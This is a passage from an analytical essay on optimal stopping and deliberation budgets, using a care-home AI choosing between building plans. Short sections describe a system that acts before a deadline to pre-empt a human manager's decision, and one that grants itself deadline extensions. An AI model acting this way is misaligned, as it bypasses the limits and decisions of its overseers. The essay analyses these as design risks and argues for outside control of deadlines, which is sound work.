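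The button example shows why. Suppose each agent reasons with one theory in the chain. By the five steps above, each theory proves that some later agent will press the button. But for any particular agent, arithmetic is enough to confirm that it found this proof and didn't press the button. Both claims can be true only if the press happens at a "step" after all the ordinary ones, which means no agent ever presses the button. The theories are therefore consistent, but they prove something false about the real world.

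Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a dilemma for one model based on formal logic. Naive designs either allow incorrect reasoning that lets an agent put off an important task forever, or run into obstacles like the Löb problem.

A weaker kind of trust avoids the false proof. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes an endless chain of sound theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. Consistency is enough to guarantee some claims. If a successor's theory includes arithmetic and proves that no step will do damage, and a calculation can check any given step, the claim must be true, because a damaging step would let the theory prove the opposite. The same holds for a proof that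 somebody will press the button by step 10. But a consistent theory can prove that somebody will press it eventually when nobody ever does. An agent that trusts only its successor's consistency would have to press the button itself or get a proof that somebody will press it by a specific step.

### Replies to the paradox

The simplest reply is that the agents' argument is an induction without a starting point. They can show that the button gets pressed if a later agent presses it, but no agent in the chain has to act regardless of what the others do. The problem disappears if every chain of successors must end. With three agents, the last can't prove that anyone will press the button after it, so it presses. The second can correctly prove that the third will press, and the first can trust the second. A finite universe would guarantee that the chain ends, as would a counter, built in by the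 first agent, that decreases with each successor. Logicians call a relation with no endless descending chains well-founded.

This reply makes some people doubt that the paradox matters, since no real agent has infinitely many successors. The usual answer is that a human sees at once that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case. A formal system that misses this fails to capture some part of human reasoning, and its designers may not know where else the same flaw would show up. That seems a fair reason to study the paradox, but weaker evidence that a real AI would behave this way.

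Another reply is to change the agents' goal. They assign utility 1 to a press at any finite step and 0 to no press, so their utility drops suddenly at infinity. If their utility function were continuous in the relevant sense, events far enough in the future would barely affect it, as under discounting. A very late press would then be worth little more than no press, and the first agent would have a reason to act now. This may guarantee good behaviour in general, but it rules out some goals that people might have. Someone might want a good civilisation to last indefinitely and deny that any finite lifetime, however long, would be almost as good.

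Another proposal uses probability instead of proof. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. It can answer at random when giving either definite answer would make that answer wrong. Reflective oracles help with the Löb problem because agents can use them to reason about others with the same abilities, but they don't resolve the procrastination paradox. Let $b_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ or some later agent presses the button, and suppose each agent $i$ must press it if $b_{i+1} < 1$.

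If $b_i$ were below 1, then $b_{i+1}$ would be below 1 too, since it covers fewer agents. Agent $i$ would then have to press, which would make $b_i$ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every $b_i$ is 1, and no agent has to press. The oracle can consistently report that somebody is certain to press the button even if no agent does. The probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano developed to avoid the Löb problem fails in the same way.

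### Mistaken trust and the missing best time

An agent can wait forever with either the button or payoffs of $1 - 1/n$, but for different reasons. Pressing the button now is as good as pressing it at any other time, so the first agent has an optimal choice. It misses that choice because it has a false belief about its successors, and would press if it knew the truth. An agent facing payoffs of $1 - 1/n$ may know exactly what it will do at every future step. If it learned that it was never going to commit, it would have a reason to commit now, but whichever step it chose, the next would have been better.

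The button example also shows that the two conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an optimal stopping rule to exist. It violates the second condition because pressing the button gives a reward of 1 even very late, while never pressing it gives 0. An optimal rule still exists, since pressing at any time is equally good.

The recursive equation for the care home has a related weakness if consultations carry no penalty, because a value of 0 at every credence is then a solution. The expected loss from waiting today is 0 because the expected loss from waiting tomorrow is 0, and so on forever. Zero is the right limit, since the system can bring its expected loss arbitrarily close to 0 by choosing a high enough threshold. But a system that used this value to make decisions would never rate building above waiting, and the equation has no term for what happens if it never builds. With a penalty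 of 1 per consultation, zero is no longer a solution. At a credence of 0.5, for example, asking would lose at least 1. The only bounded solution is then the correct one, because every further consultation has to improve an actual commitment by enough to outweigh the penalty.

A care home's AI system might put off rebuilding because next year's version of the system can decide with better evidence. That could be a good reason to wait if the improvement outweighs another year in the old building. But the system also has to check that next year's version won't put off the decision for the same reason. If it can't identify which version will commit and explain why that version won't wait, it shouldn't count on any later version to commit.

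## What do deadlines and fixed question budgets change?

A deadline determines which version of the system will commit, because the version in charge on the last day can't leave the choice to a later one. A *deliberation budget*, a limit fixed in advance on questions, time or computation, has the same effect. Either would also help the agent that gets $1 - 1/n$ for committing after $n$ steps. If step 100 is the last one available, the agent should commit there and get 0.99.

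### Reasoning backwards from the last step

Suppose the care home's owners allow a limited number of consultations, after which the system must choose a building. Once none are left, it can only build for the likelier reading, so it can calculate its expected loss for each possible lead of one reading over the other. It can then use these losses to work out what to do with one consultation left, then with two, and so on back to the start.

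- **One left.** At a tie, the system should ask. At a lead of one, a single answer can't give it a reason to switch buildings, so it should commit.
- **Two left.** At a lead of one, two opposing answers would put the other reading ahead. Asking, and stopping if the first resident agrees, has a total expected loss of 23.0 compared with 30 for committing. At a lead of two, the system should commit.
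- **Three left.** At a lead of two, asking has an expected loss of 14.0 and committing has 15.5, so the system should ask. At a lead of three, it should commit.

These thresholds match those of the look-ahead rules, so the required lead reaches four only when eight or more consultations are left. But a look-ahead agent always looks the same number of consultations ahead, while a system with a real deadline has fewer left as it goes, so the lead it requires falls.

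The system now has to keep track of two numbers, the lead and the consultations left. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for statistical tests in which an early conclusion is worth more than a late one. The tester can do as well as possible by considering only the time and the current strength of the evidence.

People don't seem to follow the optimal schedule exactly. In one experiment in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the optimal threshold was constant for most of the available time and then fell rapidly. Most participants lowered their thresholds over time, but not in that pattern.

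When to stop deliberating can also depend on how many related decisions remain. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) considers a fixed series of choices in which each answer is a clue to the next. If the correct answer changes fairly often, the best evidence threshold is nearly constant until the final choice, where it drops. If the answer rarely changes, the agent should make the final choice instantly. Likewise, a company rebuilding ten homes with similar residents would have more reason to investigate before rebuilding the first than the last.

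### A cap or a quota

Owners who set a budget of 11 consultations might mean that the system can hold up to 11, or that it must hold exactly 11 and follow the majority. The table gives the total expected loss under each arrangement, assuming a system with a cap uses it as well as possible.

| Number of consultations | Exactly this many | At most this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
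| 5 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| 7 | 19.6 | 17.8 |
| 11 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| 19 | 22.3 | 13.3 |

Eleven is the best fixed number of questions. It leaves a 7.8% chance of building the wrong home, and its total loss is 18.8, compared with 12.6 for the adaptive rule with no limit.

The system could avoid some of the waste by stopping once six residents have given the same answer, because the other five can't change the majority. It would make exactly the same choices with 8.3 consultations on average, and the total would fall to 16.2. The best rule under a cap of 11 also stops when a reversal is possible but unlikely, so it holds only 6.4 consultations on average. It makes slightly more mistakes than consulting a fixed number of residents, 8.8% compared with 7.8%, but each additional percentage point of error counts only as much as one consultation.

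Requiring a fixed number of consultations works less well if the number is too large, because the system has to hold them all. A larger cap never hurts a system that knows what resources its consultations use, because it can stop early, but it doesn't always help. A cap of 12 is no better than a cap of 11, because after 11 answers one reading must already be ahead, and the twelfth could at most produce a tie.

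The owners could also limit how long the system waits for each answer. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) studies an agent that can abandon a question before the answer arrives. This option doesn't reduce the expected total cost if the agent learns a question's cost only after getting the answer, but it can help if the cost builds up while the agent waits, as time does. Suppose nine out of ten consultations take one minute and the tenth takes 21, for an average of three. If the system gives up on any consultation that passes one minute and asks someone else, it spends about 1.1 minutes per answer. In a care home, though, the residents who take longest to answer may want different things from the others.

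### Maximising reward or information under a fixed budget

An agent that values information for its own sake will use a budget differently from one that values results. In *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a simulated foraging task. One of two patches was better, and the agent had ten time steps in the main simulations. It could use each step to make an observation, which was right 75% of the time, or to commit to a patch, which brought a gain or a loss of 100. The better patch sometimes brought a loss and the worse one a gain. After each commitment, which patch was better could change.

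One agent maximised reward, and the other maximised the reduction in its uncertainty about the patches. The researchers worked out both strategies backwards from the last step and ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. The reward-maximising agent tended to earn more on average, by roughly 25 to 33% of the reward for a correct response. But the information-maximising agent's results varied less, and the ratio of its average reward to the standard deviation was higher across a broad range of settings. When the patches were stable and the outcomes reliable, both agents stopped observing altogether, because they learned more by committing.

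When the agents ignored the future, the reward-maximising agent committed at every step and never observed. Its advantage then reversed where patches changed often or outcomes were unreliable, and it earned less than the information-maximising agent.

Barendregt and colleagues conclude that seeking information reduces risk with little loss of reward. But losing a quarter of a correct response doesn't seem negligible. The result also depends on repeated commitments whose outcomes help with later choices, whereas the care home system can build only once. At the last step, an information-maximising agent gives every action a value of 0, because nothing it learns then can reduce its uncertainty at a later step. It would therefore reach the deadline with no reason to prefer either building, even if it were almost certain which reading was correct.

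### Deadlines that arrive at random

The care home's owners might withdraw the money at any time. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu consider an agent that knows how likely the deadline is to arrive at each time but not when it will. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, $c$ for each step of delay, and $d$ for missing the deadline. They prove that the agent should commit when its credence reaches a threshold that never rises and usually falls over time.

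The proof compares the same credence at two successive times. The agent loses at least $c$ by waiting, and may lose more because the deadline is closer. So if another question isn't worth asking today, it won't be worth asking tomorrow at the same credence, and the range of credences at which the agent should continue can shrink but never widen. If the deadline has a latest possible date, the range disappears before then, after which the agent should commit whatever its credence. Frazier and Yu claim the same for any deadline that is certain to arrive eventually, but they assume in their proof that the deadline becomes almost certain to arrive at the next step. If the risk is the same at every step, the agent always faces the same choice, so the range doesn't change.

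In their simulations, each observation was right 55% of the time and the deadline came after 40 steps on average. Making the deadline less predictable lowered the thresholds and moved them earlier, because the agent had to guard against an early deadline. A higher penalty for missing the deadline also made the agent commit earlier, but the shift grew only with the logarithm of the penalty.

In the care home example, uncertainty about the deadline can more than double the expected loss. Suppose each consultation carries a 5% chance that the money disappears before the system can build, which would cause a loss of 100. The deadline then arrives after 20 consultations on average, and the system should commit at a lead of two instead of four. It misses the deadline about 16% of the time, and its total expected loss is 31.9. With a fixed limit of 20 consultations, the total would be 13.3, because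 the system could always commit in time. If the chance were 1% per consultation, the best lead would be three.

Frazier and Yu assume that the deadline never becomes less imminent as time passes. A fixed date and a constant 5% risk both satisfy this assumption, but some real deadlines don't. If an inspector will close the home either in the second week or not for another year, the system should hurry at first. If the home is still open after the second week, the system can require more confidence before committing.

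### When the absence of a deadline is evidence

A deadline may also depend on what the agent is trying to find out. Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025), in *Grab It Before It's Gone*, use the example of a company interviewing a job applicant who may accept another offer first. Strong applicants tend to leave sooner, so the company has to hurry most when the applicant is worth hiring, and an applicant who stays available for a long time is more likely to be weak. Campbell and colleagues allow for a wide range of deadlines and find that the best threshold need not change steadily and may even jump.

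Alaa and van der Schaar, in *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, study an agent trying to predict an adverse event that would end its deliberation, such as a hospital deciding whether to move a patient to intensive care. Their model separately penalizes failing to predict the event, false alarms, delay, each observation, and letting the event happen before deciding.

Suppose that in the care home, frail residents have a 5% chance each week of a serious accident that would close the old building if Reading A is correct, and no such risk if Reading B is correct. After ten weeks without an accident, the system's credence in A should fall from 0.5 to 0.37, even if it has consulted nobody. If A is correct, the system becomes more confident in the wrong reading until the accident happens.

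Alaa and van der Schaar call this "leaning towards denial" and state that the agent's credence in the event falls on average over time. That is true only while the event hasn't happened. In the care home, there is a 20% chance of an accident within ten weeks, and an accident would raise the credence in A to 1. Once the average includes those cases, it stays at 0.5, as it should for an agent that updates correctly. The quiet weeks are evidence, and the system would be wrong to ignore them. But a designer should make sure the system estimates the accident risk well, because the system relies on that estimate whenever it waits.

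They also prove that the agent can choose the time of its next observation as soon as it makes the current one. Between observations, its credence changes only in a way it can predict, so waiting gives it no new reason to look. The best interval balances how much the agent expects to learn against the risk that the event happens first. Leifer and Slud (2002) use a similar schedule for clinical trials in which researchers examine the data only at certain times and can choose the next date based on all the results so far.

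### What happens when time runs out

A deadline guarantees a commitment only if something makes the agent commit when the deadline arrives. The *default action* is what the agent does if the deadline passes or the question budget runs out before the agent's other conditions for commitment are met. For the care home, the default so far has been to build for the likelier reading. The owners could instead set the default to keeping the old building or letting the manager choose.

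Suppose that keeping the old building loses 40, so it is worse than the right new building but better than a random choice. Suppose also that the manager, as before, would choose correctly nine times in ten, for an expected loss of 10. Waiting for the default has no further cost. This is what the system should do with one consultation left:

| Lead | Default: likelier reading | Default: old building | Default: manager chooses |
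|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask | Ask | Wait |
| 1 | Commit | Ask | Wait |
| 2 | Commit | Commit | Ask |
| 3 | Commit | Commit | Ask |
| 4 | Commit | Commit | Commit |

When the default is to follow the more likely interpretation, the system gains nothing by letting time run out, since it could make the same choice itself. This default always ends the deliberation, but it can commit the system irreversibly on very little evidence. For example, if the owners ended the deliberation before the first consultation, the system would have to pick a building at random.

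When the lead is one, it is worth asking one more question if the system can keep the old building, because it can then avoid choosing at random if the resident disagrees. "Do nothing" is therefore a useful default if the present situation is tolerable. If keeping the old building lost more than 50, it would be worse than choosing at random, and the system should act as in the first column.

Frazier and Yu assume that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for an error, which rules out defaults that are better than guessing. They note that with a milder penalty, an uncertain agent may prefer to run out of time, and that the range of credences at which it continues may then widen as the deadline approaches. Campbell and colleagues' hiring problem has a default that is better than guessing, because the company gains and loses nothing if it rejects the applicant. If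 observations are free, the company never benefits from rejecting early, since it can keep watching and reject at the end.

In the manager's column, the system initially expects to lose 10 by waiting for the manager and 12.6 by consulting residents and choosing for itself, so it should consult nobody, even with an unlimited budget. This is reasonable if the manager already knows the residents well. But if the owners expected the system to gather evidence for the manager, this default would leave the manager without it. The owners could avoid this by requiring the system to give the manager a minimum number of interviews and having the manager use them.

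The opposite problem arises if the system expects the manager to be right only 60% of the time, for an expected loss of 40. Just before the deadline, it would build at a lead of one, with a credence of 0.7, instead of letting the manager decide. Giving a human the decision by default can therefore give the system a reason to act first. To prevent this, the owners would have to both set a deadline and withhold the authority to build, so that the system can recommend a building early but can't start one.

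### Is a deadline arbitrary?

The care home's numbers give no reason to set the limit at 11 rather than 10 or 15. Clerico and colleagues point out that most experiments that collect data in stages have no single natural deadline, though an earlier result is usually better. A hard deadline represents this preference badly because it gives a conclusion full value up to the last step and none afterwards, so by itself it provides no reason to finish early.

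Their alternative gives each finishing time $t$ its own reward. One choice is $e^{-t/T}$, which falls gradually at a rate set by the time scale $T$. Leifer and Slud similarly penalize correct decisions that come late. If a designer knows how much harm delay does, telling the agent is better than imposing a deadline. In the care home, the penalty of 1 per consultation already gives the system enough reason to stop, and adding a cap of 11 only raises its expected loss from 12.6 to 15.2.

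The main argument for a deadline is that the designer may have misjudged the harm from delay. Suppose each consultation also holds up the building work, and the designer left out the resulting harm of 4, so the true loss per consultation is 5. A system that still waits for a lead of four will lose 50 on average, the same as choosing at random on the first day. With a cap of 11, it will lose 41. A system designed with the true figure would commit at a lead of two and lose 32.8.

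The cap therefore acts as insurance against underestimating the harm of delay. It raises the expected loss by 2.6 if the estimate was right and lowers it by 9 if delay was five times as harmful. The break-even probability is about 22%, so a designer who thinks the larger figure has a one in four chance of being correct should accept the cap. Setting the cap still requires judgement, but so does estimating the harm of delay, and people may find it easier to say how long they are willing to wait than how much harm each week does. If a question does less harm than estimated, the system already commits too early, and a cap makes this worse.

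### An agent that can extend its own deadline

Backward reasoning from a final step fails if more steps can follow it. Under a cap of 11 consultations, the system uses the last one in about 7% of runs, and those runs always end with a lead of one. Committing at that point has an expected loss of 30, which up to two more consultations would reduce to 23.0. If the system can grant itself two more, it should do so by its own estimates, and it may then have the same reason to extend again.

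A system that knows it can get more questions will also behave differently from the start. It would accept a smaller lead near the deadline only if it expected to run out, so it will keep requiring a lead of four and the cap will have no effect. This does no harm if the estimated loss from delay is correct. But if the true loss per consultation is 5, the expected loss rises from 41 back to 50. A system that doesn't know about the error will see every extension as an improvement, so its own judgement can't determine when the cap should apply.

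Someone other than the system therefore has to control the deadline. The owners might grant an extension if the system discovers a third reading of "comfort", because they didn't allow for that when they set the budget. Evenly divided answers are a weaker reason, since the owners could have predicted that some runs would end that way. The owners also have to define what counts as a consultation. Otherwise the system could count interviews with eight residents at one meeting, or a conversation that lasts a month, as a single consultation.

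## How can an agent decide how long to think?

The owners of the care home can count consultations, but the system can also spend time working out what the answers it already has imply. Suppose the interviews are over and the system has hours of recorded conversation. A skim favours Reading A. Closer study might show that the residents who praised the quiet also asked for locks on their doors, which would favour Reading B. The system's credence should then change even though it has gathered no new evidence.

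### Thinking without new evidence

The usual account of updating describes how an agent's credences should change after an observation. It assumes that the agent already sees everything its evidence implies, so it doesn't directly cover how long to think. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) gives an example in which this assumption fails. An agent can take $100 or an amount fixed by a formula, such as nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. An agent that saw every implication would know from the formula which option pays more, but a real agent has to calculate or guess.

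Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adopts the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal that thinking rules out "personally possible" worlds, much as an observation rules out ways the world might have been. Personally possible worlds seem possible to the agent, even though some of them contradict themselves. Pettigrew's example is a student who wonders whether "if p, then if p then p" is true whatever p is. The student starts with four possibilities, because the formula might be true or false when p is true, and true or false when p is false. The student considers all four equally likely, so their credence that the formula is always true is 1/4. Checking the case where p is true rules out two possibilities and raises that credence to 1/2. Checking the other case raises it to 1.

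On this account, Good's theorem applies to thinking as well as to asking. Skyrms had already extended the theorem to agents that trust their own reflection, and Hacking's proposal adds a description of what the reflection does. The proposal also explains why an agent can reasonably be unsure of a difficult theorem but not of an easy one, which it could settle with almost no effort. But the account covers only results that the agent has already listed as possible. It doesn't cover a third reading of "comfort" that occurs to the care home system while it studies the transcripts, because that reading wasn't among the worlds the system started with.

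Pettigrew applies the same rule to ending an inquiry as to any other choice, so an agent should stop when some other available action has a higher expected utility than continuing. An agent may therefore be right to abandon an inquiry that it was right to begin. The stakes might fall, the work might turn out harder than expected, or a better method might appear, as when a detective searching a day of camera footage learns that a DNA test is cheap.

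Pettigrew also argues that someone who has to act halfway through an inquiry should normally use their current credences, since going back to the earlier ones would ignore what they have learned. The exceptions are inquiries in which one step misleads on its own and a later step would correct it. A glance at the unmarked clock, which leads to the wrong bet on odd or even, could be such a step. He finds few cases like this and suspects that they are even rarer in logical reasoning. So a system that has to stop thinking early can usually act on what it has worked out so far.

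### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for computers in their work on rational metareasoning, which means reasoning about how to reason. The *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the chosen action, less the cost of the time used:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \sum_r p(r)\,\max_a EU(a \mid r) \;-\; \max_a EU(a) \;-\; \text{cost of the time } c \text{ takes}$$

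Here $c$ is a computation, such as simulating a week in the wards, and $r$ is a possible result. The first two terms have the same form as the value of information. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and act once none has a value above zero.

According to Liu's (1999) summary of the account in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, computing is pointless if the time it takes outweighs the gain or if it can't make a difference. A simulation, like a consultation, has no value for the decision if it couldn't change which building the system chooses, even if it makes the system's estimates more accurate.

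*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defines a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, and describes its use in a high-stakes medical domain. The program uses an incomplete description of how its methods usually perform to decide how much effort to put into a problem before acting, so it doesn't need to know exactly what further work will produce.

A computation, like a consultation, may be worthless alone but valuable as part of a longer plan. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) notes that choosing computations optimally is intractable. It proposes a learning method based on the value of exactly one more computation and the value of perfect information, which are both easier to calculate. The true value lies between the two. In the care home at a credence of 0.7, for example, one more answer is worth 0 and perfect information is worth 30. The optimal plan reduces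 the expected loss from error by 26.7, before any deduction for the consultations.

### When to interrupt an anytime algorithm

An *anytime algorithm* has an answer available from the start and tends to improve it the longer it runs, so it can be stopped at any moment and its current answer used. Often a separate program, called a monitor, determines when to stop it by comparing the likely improvement with what would be lost by waiting.

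Suppose the company is rebuilding many homes, and the interviews at each are over. After skimming the transcripts, the system has a credence of 0.7 in one interpretation. Each further hour of study delays the work, which counts as a loss of 3. The system has records from earlier homes showing how often it was right after each amount of study.

| Hours of study | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected loss from error | Total expected loss |
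|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 20 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 10 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 7 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.935 | 6.5 | 24.5 |

If the system has to study every home for the same time, it should stop after three hours. The third hour reduces the expected loss from error by 4, which is more than the 3 it adds in delay, but the fourth reduces it by only 2.

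These figures are averages, and a monitor can do better by looking at each home. Suppose the transcripts are clear in half the homes. After an hour the system has a credence of 0.98, and further study wouldn't help. In the other half the transcripts conflict, and after an hour its credence is only 0.62. The expected loss from error in those homes is 38 at that point and falls to 26, 18, 14 and 12 over the next four hours. The monitor should stop the system after one hour in the clear homes and after four in the others. The total expected loss is then 5 in the clear homes and 26 in the others, for an average of 15.5 instead of 19.

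Monitoring also takes time, and so does working out whether it is worthwhile. In this example, monitoring saves 3.5 per home, so if the check took more than 70 minutes, the system would do better to skip it and study every home for three hours.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

Deciding how long to think takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. The statistician Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as one more act to decide on would lead to an endless regress.

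Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, calls the original problem P and writes F(P) for the problem of how much effort to spend on P. If $\Pi$ is the payoff from the decision $X(T)$ that an agent reaches after effort $T$, and each unit of effort costs $C$, then F(P) is to choose $T$ to maximise

$$E\{\Pi[X(T)]\} - CT$$

Finding the row with the lowest total in the table above solves a problem of this kind. But F(P) is often more complicated than P, so it is odd to assume that an agent unable to solve P can solve F(P) perfectly. If solving F(P) also takes effort, the agent faces F(F(P)), and so on.

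Conlisk advises economists to consider P and F(P) and, at least at first, to ignore the rest. He admits this may be only a compromise of expedience, and he quotes the economist Leif Johansen: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." The table suggests why the compromise often does little harm. Studying for two or four hours instead of three adds only 1 to the total, so the system shouldn't spend more than 20 minutes choosing among them. Each higher problem usually matters less than the one below it, although an agent can't be sure of this in a new situation without some thought.

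Lipman asks whether it is consistent to describe an agent as limited and also as choosing the best procedure available to it. He starts with the agent's possible actions and adds every procedure for choosing among them. The agent may be unsure how well those procedures work, so he adds procedures for investigating them, and so on. He proves that if this sequence continues long enough, it reaches a point where nothing new appears. The list then contains every option for resolving the agent's uncertainty, including its uncertainty about the options themselves, and the agent chooses whichever it thinks best.

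The sequence may have to continue beyond all the finite levels, because a procedure could include one question about each level and so belong to none of them. An ordinary infinite sequence is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and concerns finitely many matters, and if the number of steps is limited. A real computer with a deadline seems to meet these conditions. But the theorist constructs the sequence and the agent doesn't work through it, so Lipman's result shows that the description is coherent but doesn't help a care home system choose between three hours and four. The system's opinion of what is best may also be badly wrong.

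The philosopher Philippe Mongin is less optimistic. In *Does optimization imply rationality?* (2000), he points out that an infinite regress is harmless if, from some level on, every higher level gives the same recommendation, but he then gives an example in which this never happens.

A firm chooses its output according to the wage, and pays programmers that same wage to calculate the best output. A rule that sets different outputs for different wages costs more to calculate than one that sets a single output. If the wage is 10 and the best output at that wage is 500, the firm would save money by using the rule "always produce 500". But the firm then needs a second rule to pick the right constant rule for each wage. That rule also varies with the wage, so it is expensive too, and at the next level the firm would replace it with a constant rule as well. This regress never settles unless the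 same output is best at every wage.

Mongin concludes that optimising may not be rational, since the principle can fail to support its own use. The example supports this less than it first seems to, because if all constant rules cost the same, the firm produces 500 at every level and only the method of arriving at 500 changes. Mongin also notes that the regress would behave quite differently if the wage didn't affect the cost of calculation at every level.

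*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that hierarchies like Lipman's and Mongin's have little to do with the problems that limited agents face, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the last and soon adds little. It proposes judging actions separately from the deliberation behind them, so a reasonable search method can lead to an unreasonable choice. For example, someone looking for a conference hotel might sensibly decide to take the first room under $150 and within five miles, and so miss a much better one for $100 that is six miles away.

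### How hard is it to find the best time?

Reches, Kalech and Stern (2011) prove in *When to Stop?* that F(P) can be hard. For an agent that receives information over time and loses something by waiting, computing the best time to decide is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Some cases of the agent's problem are still easy, such as planning the care home's consultations, because only the lead matters there.

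They also propose a faster approximation that is deliberately pessimistic. Waiting is guaranteed to be optimal whenever the approximation recommends it, but the approximation may also recommend stopping too early. The look-ahead rules have the same property. Reches and colleagues report that the approximation made near-optimal decisions in their tests and took much less time than the exact method. For an irreversible choice, though, committing too early is a worse error than waiting too long. A designer could rely on the approximation when it recommends waiting, but require a separate check before the agent commits.

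### Does a fixed budget end the regress?

A designer can give the system a fixed amount of computation, such as three hours per home, so that the system doesn't have to decide how long to think. The regress remains, because the designer has to decide on the limit and when to stop thinking about it. But the designer can set the limit once for many homes, before any of them is waiting for a decision.

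An agent should base its budget for thinking on experience of similar problems. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* recommends analysing past problem-solving offline and giving more weight to the challenges the system is likely to meet. But according to Conlisk, an agent that adjusts its effort over a series of problems can settle on the right amount only if the best amount is the same for all of them and its adjustments converge.

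A budget that is right on average can therefore fail badly in a particular case. Suppose most residents of one home speak a language that the system has to translate first. After three hours of study, its expected loss is still 30. A fourth hour would reduce it to 12 and a fifth to 6. With the delay included, the total expected loss is 39 for three hours of study, compared with 30 for no study and 21 for five hours. The designer may still have chosen the best single budget for the company's homes as a group.

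Deciding how long to think is especially hard when an agent is committing to an interpretation of its values, because such commitments may be rare or even unique. A company building a hundred homes can accept a bad result in one of them, but a company building a single home has to base its limit on planning time on other problems, and may have little evidence that they are similar. A limit on computation is therefore safer if reaching it leads to a reversible default or a referral to somebody else than if it forces the system to commit.

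### Abandoning a line of reasoning

Language models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and on difficult problems much of this is wasted. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a model abstain partway through. They assign abstaining a value between 0 and 1, representing the worth of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the value of continuing is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the reasoning so far. The model abstains when this probability falls below the value of abstaining.

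A small network estimates the probability that the model's final answer will be right. It learns from the model's internal activations during past attempts, each labelled by whether the final answer was right. The network makes a new estimate after each token (a word or fragment of a word) and adds very little computation.

The rule was tested on two small models, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, with school-level and competition-level mathematics problems. On the competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. Qwen2.5 got 43% right without abstaining, 91% with the rule and 75% with the best alternative. On the school problems, both models started at 87% or 88% and reached 99%. At 90% abstention, the rule also saved 92 to 95% as many tokens as a method that decides before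 the reasoning begins.

High accuracy on the questions a model answers isn't enough to show that abstaining is worthwhile. Phi-3 answered only a tenth of the problems and got 64% of those right, or about 6% of the total. By skipping the rest, it lost more than half of the correct answers it would otherwise have given. Abstaining that often makes sense only if wrong answers do real harm or whoever receives the skipped questions can answer them.

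The alternatives included rules that decide once, after 20 tokens on the school problems or 100 on the competition problems. These rules have the same weakness as a fixed budget. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the positions are arbitrary and argue that no principle could determine the best one in advance, because it varies with the model, the problems and the desired rate of abstention.

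Their own rule can still make a system abstain too soon, because it compares abstaining now with finishing the attempt and leaves out the option of continuing for a while and abstaining later. Suppose the care home system expects a loss of 10 if it refers the decision to the manager, and a total loss of 15.5 if it studies the transcripts and always decides for itself. A rule of this kind would then refer the decision immediately for every home. But the system could study for an hour, choose the building if the transcripts are clear, and refer the decision if they aren't. Its total expected loss would be 5 in the half of homes with clear transcripts and 13 in the others, for an average of 9.

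Davidov and colleagues recognise this problem when they note that a rule that decides at a later fixed position can do better than theirs if reasoning that looked hopeless recovers. They prove that their rule is the best possible only if the underlying model is itself optimal. On a question with a correct answer, such a model would always find it and never need to abstain. For ordinary models, the rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as never abstaining, provided the probability estimates are exact.

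The estimates were good enough to rank attempts, even when the researchers trained the network on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the other. A ranking is enough if the designer only wants the model to abandon a chosen share of questions. If the designer sets the cutoff at the actual value of referral, the probabilities have to be accurate, and the researchers found that their accuracy could be improved. The researchers also had thousands of problems with known answers to train the network on. To estimate whether further thought would lead it to the right reading of "comfort", the care home system would need records of earlier homes where somebody had established which reading was right.

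## How well do stopping rules work in AI assistants?

For everyday requests, researchers do have records of which reading was right. One set of test questions includes "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?", along with the versions of the film the person might mean and the right answer for each. This problem is much smaller than the care home's, because the person knows which version they mean, can say so in a sentence, and loses little if the assistant gets it wrong. The residents may never have thought about the difference between feeling at ease and living as they choose. But an assistant deciding whether to ask "which version?" is still choosing between deferral and commitment, and researchers can measure how well it chooses.

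### Clarify or commit

Dong and colleagues turned the value of information into a procedure that a language model can follow without extra training. The model estimates every input to the calculation. At each turn, it considers several questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. It predicts how a user with each possible intention would answer, then re-estimates how likely each intention is given each answer. It asks the best question if the expected benefit of that one answer outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise commits.

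The researchers tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In the first, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real patient's account, for a reward of 10. In the third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices. The fourth was a simulated online shop, where they had removed details such as size and colour from the user's request.

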